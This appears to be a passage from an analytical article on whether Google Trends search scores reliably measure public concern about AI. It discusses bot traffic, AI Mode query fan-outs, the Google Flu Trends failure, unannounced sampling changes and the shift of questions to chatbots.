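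News would not usually produce this shape either. In the Ebola model, about three-quarters of the searches that a video prompted came on the first day. Stories about AI risk would have had to appear at a steady rate to keep searches high for eight weeks, and then stop overnight.

Nobody seems to have published a confirmed cause. Whatever the cause, it may also explain that June's rise in searches about AI privacy and regulation.

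*Could query fan outs impact Google Trends demand data*, a blog post by the marketing agency Assertive Media, describes another strange change, in worldwide searches for "seo" (search engine optimisation, the work of getting websites to rank higher). Search interest changed gradually for 20 years, then rose almost vertically in 2025 and 2026 to an all-time high.

### Searches by computer programs

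A program that searches for "AI risk" every few minutes could make the phrase's score rise and fall abruptly, because the extra searches would start and stop when someone switched the program on and off. Marketing firms use such programs to check where websites rank in Google's results. It would not take many extra searches to raise the score of a rare phrase. If people search for it 2,000 times a day and programs add another 2,000, its score doubles.

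Google filters out most automated searches but leaves some in Google Trends, because removing them would show the people behind them that Google had detected them. In April 2026, Google also said this helped protect other products "where high-fidelity search data is critical". By July, Google had removed that explanation and said automated searches appeared only "in very rare cases". The new wording does not show whether the number of automated searches had changed.

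*Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google began blocking rank-checking programs around 11 September 2026. If Google Trends had been counting some of these programs' searches, the block could have lowered scores without any change in what people searched for. *November Click Spikes In Google Search Console Are Bot Traffic* (Haynes, 2026) attributes a sudden rise in clicks in Google's reporting tool for website owners to automated programs. Neither case explains the events of 2025, but both show how programs can distort data about online behaviour.

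Assertive Media suspects that Google's AI is inflating the search figures. AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot, splits a person's question into several searches and runs them all. The agency cites research that found an average of 9 to 11 searches per question. If Google Trends counted these, one person asking whether to worry about AI could add around ten searches to the figures.

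Google says it excludes searches made by AI from its figures. Assertive Media doubts that the filter catches everything, but its main evidence is the shape of the charts. AI Mode is also an unlikely explanation for the June jump. Google did not withdraw it on 2 August, so Google would have had to start counting its searches by mistake in June and fix the error in August. AI agents from other companies are a more plausible source of wrongly counted searches, because some use an ordinary web browser and are harder to tell apart from people.

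### How to test the explanations

A fault at Google could also have raised the scores for eight weeks, whereas ordinary sampling error would have made them go up and down. Google's data products do have faults. Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, reported that for nearly a year from May 2025, an error inflated Google's counts of how often websites appeared in its search results. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Trends Stalled With Four Hour Filter* (2025), a list of recent trending searches in New York showed only two entries on 12 August 2025 instead of the usual dozens. Neither fault matches the dates of the AI jump.

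Several checks could help to separate the explanations:

| Check | If people were more interested | If programs made the searches | If Google's data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated terms, such as "gardening tips" | No jump on the same dates | Probably no jump | Some may jump or fall on the same dates |
| Other countries | Bigger rises where the story was in the news | Rises may be limited to a few countries | Many countries may change on the same day |
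| Related queries | Varied wording, with names from the news | The same few phrases repeated | Little change in wording |
| A fresh download | The jump remains | The jump probably remains | The jump may disappear if Google has corrected the data |
| Wikipedia page views | More views of articles on AI risk | Little change | Little change |

Searches for unrelated terms would be a good first check, because a jump in searches for gardening tips on 5 June would point to a problem with the data. Wikipedia is also useful because it publishes daily page views and tries to separate human readers from programs, but it is not fully independent of Google, which sends it many of its readers.

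Comparing weekdays with weekends is another way to test where the extra searches came from. If office workers were looking up "AI risk" for their jobs, they should have made fewer of these searches on weekends, whereas a program could have run at the same rate every day. The 58 days included eight full weekends, enough for a regular dip to show.

Until someone publishes these checks, the sudden changes in the search figures are more likely to reflect automated searches or a data problem than a rise in public worry. Pew's survey from that June also found almost no change in concern since the previous August.

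### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of search data is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It estimated how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms, one or two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its figures. Google's engineers compared 50 million search queries with past CDC data and chose the 45 that gave the best match. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with CDC data that the engineers had held back for testing.

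The system then missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009. Google revised it, but it later overestimated flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 flu season, and at one point the following winter they were more than double the CDC's figure. A simple forecast from three-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate, and combining CDC data with the search estimates worked better still.

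One problem was that Google chose the queries by comparing 50 million candidates with only 1,152 flu data points. Some were bound to match by chance or because they followed the seasons. Searches about high-school basketball rose in winter along with flu, and the engineers had to remove them. Researchers who look for AI phrases that match a survey could make the same mistake, especially if the survey has only a few dates.

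Lazer and colleagues also argued that Google had changed what people typed. In 2011 it began to suggest more searches, and in 2012 it started to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone with a cold might see flu in the results and then search for flu treatments, so flu searches could rise even if flu cases did not.

News coverage may have added to the errors in the winter of 2012–13, but it does not adequately explain why the estimates were too high almost every week for two years. Lazer and colleagues could not measure how much each change had contributed because they could not see Google's internal data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, but researchers still use them for comparison, as in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics*.

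Autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a query, can raise search figures for questions about AI because it draws on common and trending searches. If a headline makes "will AI take over the world" popular, Google may suggest it to someone who has typed only "will AI". That person may click on it out of curiosity and help to keep it popular.

AI features may also be changing how people phrase their searches. Google's *Year in Search 2025* (2025) reports that searches for "Tell me about…" rose 70% in a year, and those beginning "How do I…" rose 25%. Google links its new AI features to more conversational questions. If people who once typed "is AI dangerous" now type "tell me about the dangers of AI", researchers who track only the older phrase will see a decline even if public fear has not changed.

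Analysts discovered the errors in search-based flu estimates because they could compare the estimates with the CDC's weekly figures. Nobody publishes a weekly measure of fear about AI, so a similar error could go unnoticed for years.

### Changes to Google's data

Google marks three changes with notes on its charts:

- From 1 January 2011, it improved how it assigned searches to places.
- From 1 January 2016, it improved its system for collecting data.
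- From 1 January 2022, it improved that system again.

The notes don't show how much each change affected the scores. *Infodemiologists Beware* gives some idea for 2022, using the restricted Google data for health researchers. Google told those researchers that it would use a "more comprehensive sample". It made the change on 18 July 2022 and applied it to all data from 1 January that year.

The study's author had already downloaded weekly data on 421 subjects in 30 countries that June for another project, and did so again four days after the change. The typical correlation between the old and new figures was about 0.96 for each year from 2019 to 2021, but 0.26 for the first 21 weeks of 2022. Those weeks made up 12% of the period but contained 79% of the unusually large differences between the downloads. Three-quarters of the large differences in 2022 were increases.

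Some of the drop in correlation could come from comparing 21 weeks instead of a full year, because a shorter period contains less of the seasonal rise and fall that makes two series match. But this would not explain why so many of the large differences occurred in 2022.

This change matters for research on AI because many studies compare searches before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Stewart found in February 2023 that searches for AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years, a period that included the change in January 2022. Google's new sample could account for some of that growth, though probably not all of it. The 2023 analysis of whether extinction warnings distract people was not affected, because its data began on 1 January 2022.

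Google does not always announce changes on its charts. When Djorno and colleagues found more zeros in data from 2024, they could only suspect a change. Between April and July 2026, Google added a section to its help page about the random fluctuations that protect users' privacy, but did not say when it had started adding them. Researchers can guard against unannounced changes by keeping their old downloads. *Infodemiologists Beware* used old downloads that had been kept by chance.

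### Whether questions in AI Mode count

Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, based on data from the analytics company Similarweb. The average number of questions per session had more than doubled since January. Google also directs people to AI Mode. In *Google's Last Last Year in Search*, Crotty noticed that a "learn more" button on Google's 2025 list of top searches had become "catch me up in AI mode".

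Google Trends data exclude the searches that AI Mode runs internally. Google does not say on its help page whether the data include the questions people type into AI Mode, but it describes the data as "searches people make on Google every day", which could include those questions.

*Analyzing and modeling public interest in fishery resources* (Ota and Hayashizaki, 2026) concludes that queries generated by Google's AI are unlikely to affect search scores directly. That is a fair conclusion, and the paper's data on Japanese searches about fish ended in 2023 anyway. But it doesn't establish how the scores are affected when someone asks AI Mode whether AI will kill us.

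Google's other reports provide little information about AI searches. *Google's AI Search Data Is Growing, But The Gaps Remain* (Southern, 2026) reports that website owners still could not see individual AI search queries in July. *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 400 advertising accounts that found no clear shift towards longer queries. Such a shift would be expected if Google's reports to advertisers included many conversational questions.

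AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, may affect searches that suggest fear more than most others. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) tested 55,393 trending queries over 40 days that spring and found summaries for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the rest. Many phrases that analysts count as signs of fear are questions, such as "will AI take my job". A person who reads a summary may stop there, when they would previously have tried two or three more searches, or the summary may raise a new worry and lead them to search again.

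The effect could also differ between countries. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found AI answers in Google results in 229 countries and territories in 2025, but not in France. If searches about AI fell in Germany but not in France that year, Germans might have found their answers sooner rather than lost interest.

### When people ask chatbots instead

Many questions never reach Google. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages that sought information, the use most like a web search, rose from 14% to 24% in a year.

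Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* says that people "are searching more than ever", and Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, describes further growth. Google Trends divides the searches for a phrase by all searches, so this growth can lower the score for a phrase about fear.

Suppose people in one country ask 10,000 worried questions about AI each week. They type 80% into Google and the rest into chatbots. Two years later they are more worried and ask 15,000 a week, but only 45% go to Google. Meanwhile, the country's total Google searches grow from 100 million to 110 million a week.

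| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Worried questions per week | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Put to Google | 8,000 | 6,750 |
| All Google searches | 100 million | 110 million |
| Share of Google searches | 0.0080% | 0.0061% |
| Score | 100 | 77 |

The number of worried questions has risen by half, but the score has fallen by 23%. About 59% of the questions would still have to go to Google for the score to stay at 100.

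People who switch from search engines to chatbots may also have different worries from those who don't. Pew found in 2025 that 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all adults. Young adults have grown more concerned about AI since 2023, and Google Trends could miss much of that change if they take more of their questions to chatbots.

### Studying chatbot conversations

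Chatbot conversations could replace some of the missing search data, and they contain more detail. A Google search for "is AI dangerous" doesn't include the person's reason for asking, but a chatbot user may explain that they are writing an essay or are worried about their children.

*How People Use ChatGPT* shows that a company can study many conversations without staff reading them. The researchers used AI to sort about 1.1 million conversations by subject and purpose. But their categories cover uses such as writing and practical advice, and none measures fear of AI. The sample also left out business accounts and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Outside researchers can't search the conversations for worries about extinction.

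*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of 1 million conversations with ChatGPT. The people in it received free access to the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for developers, so they probably knew more about AI than most people. They also agreed to let researchers collect their messages, which may have discouraged some of them from discussing private fears.

A company could publish a weekly figure for the share of its users who ask whether AI is dangerous. It would need to count people instead of messages, because one anxious person might send 50 messages in an evening. It would also need to separate sincere questions from jokes, role play and attempts to make the chatbot say something alarming. Even then, a new version of the chatbot could change the figure. If the new version ended its answers with an offer to explain the risks of AI, more people would ask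 about them.
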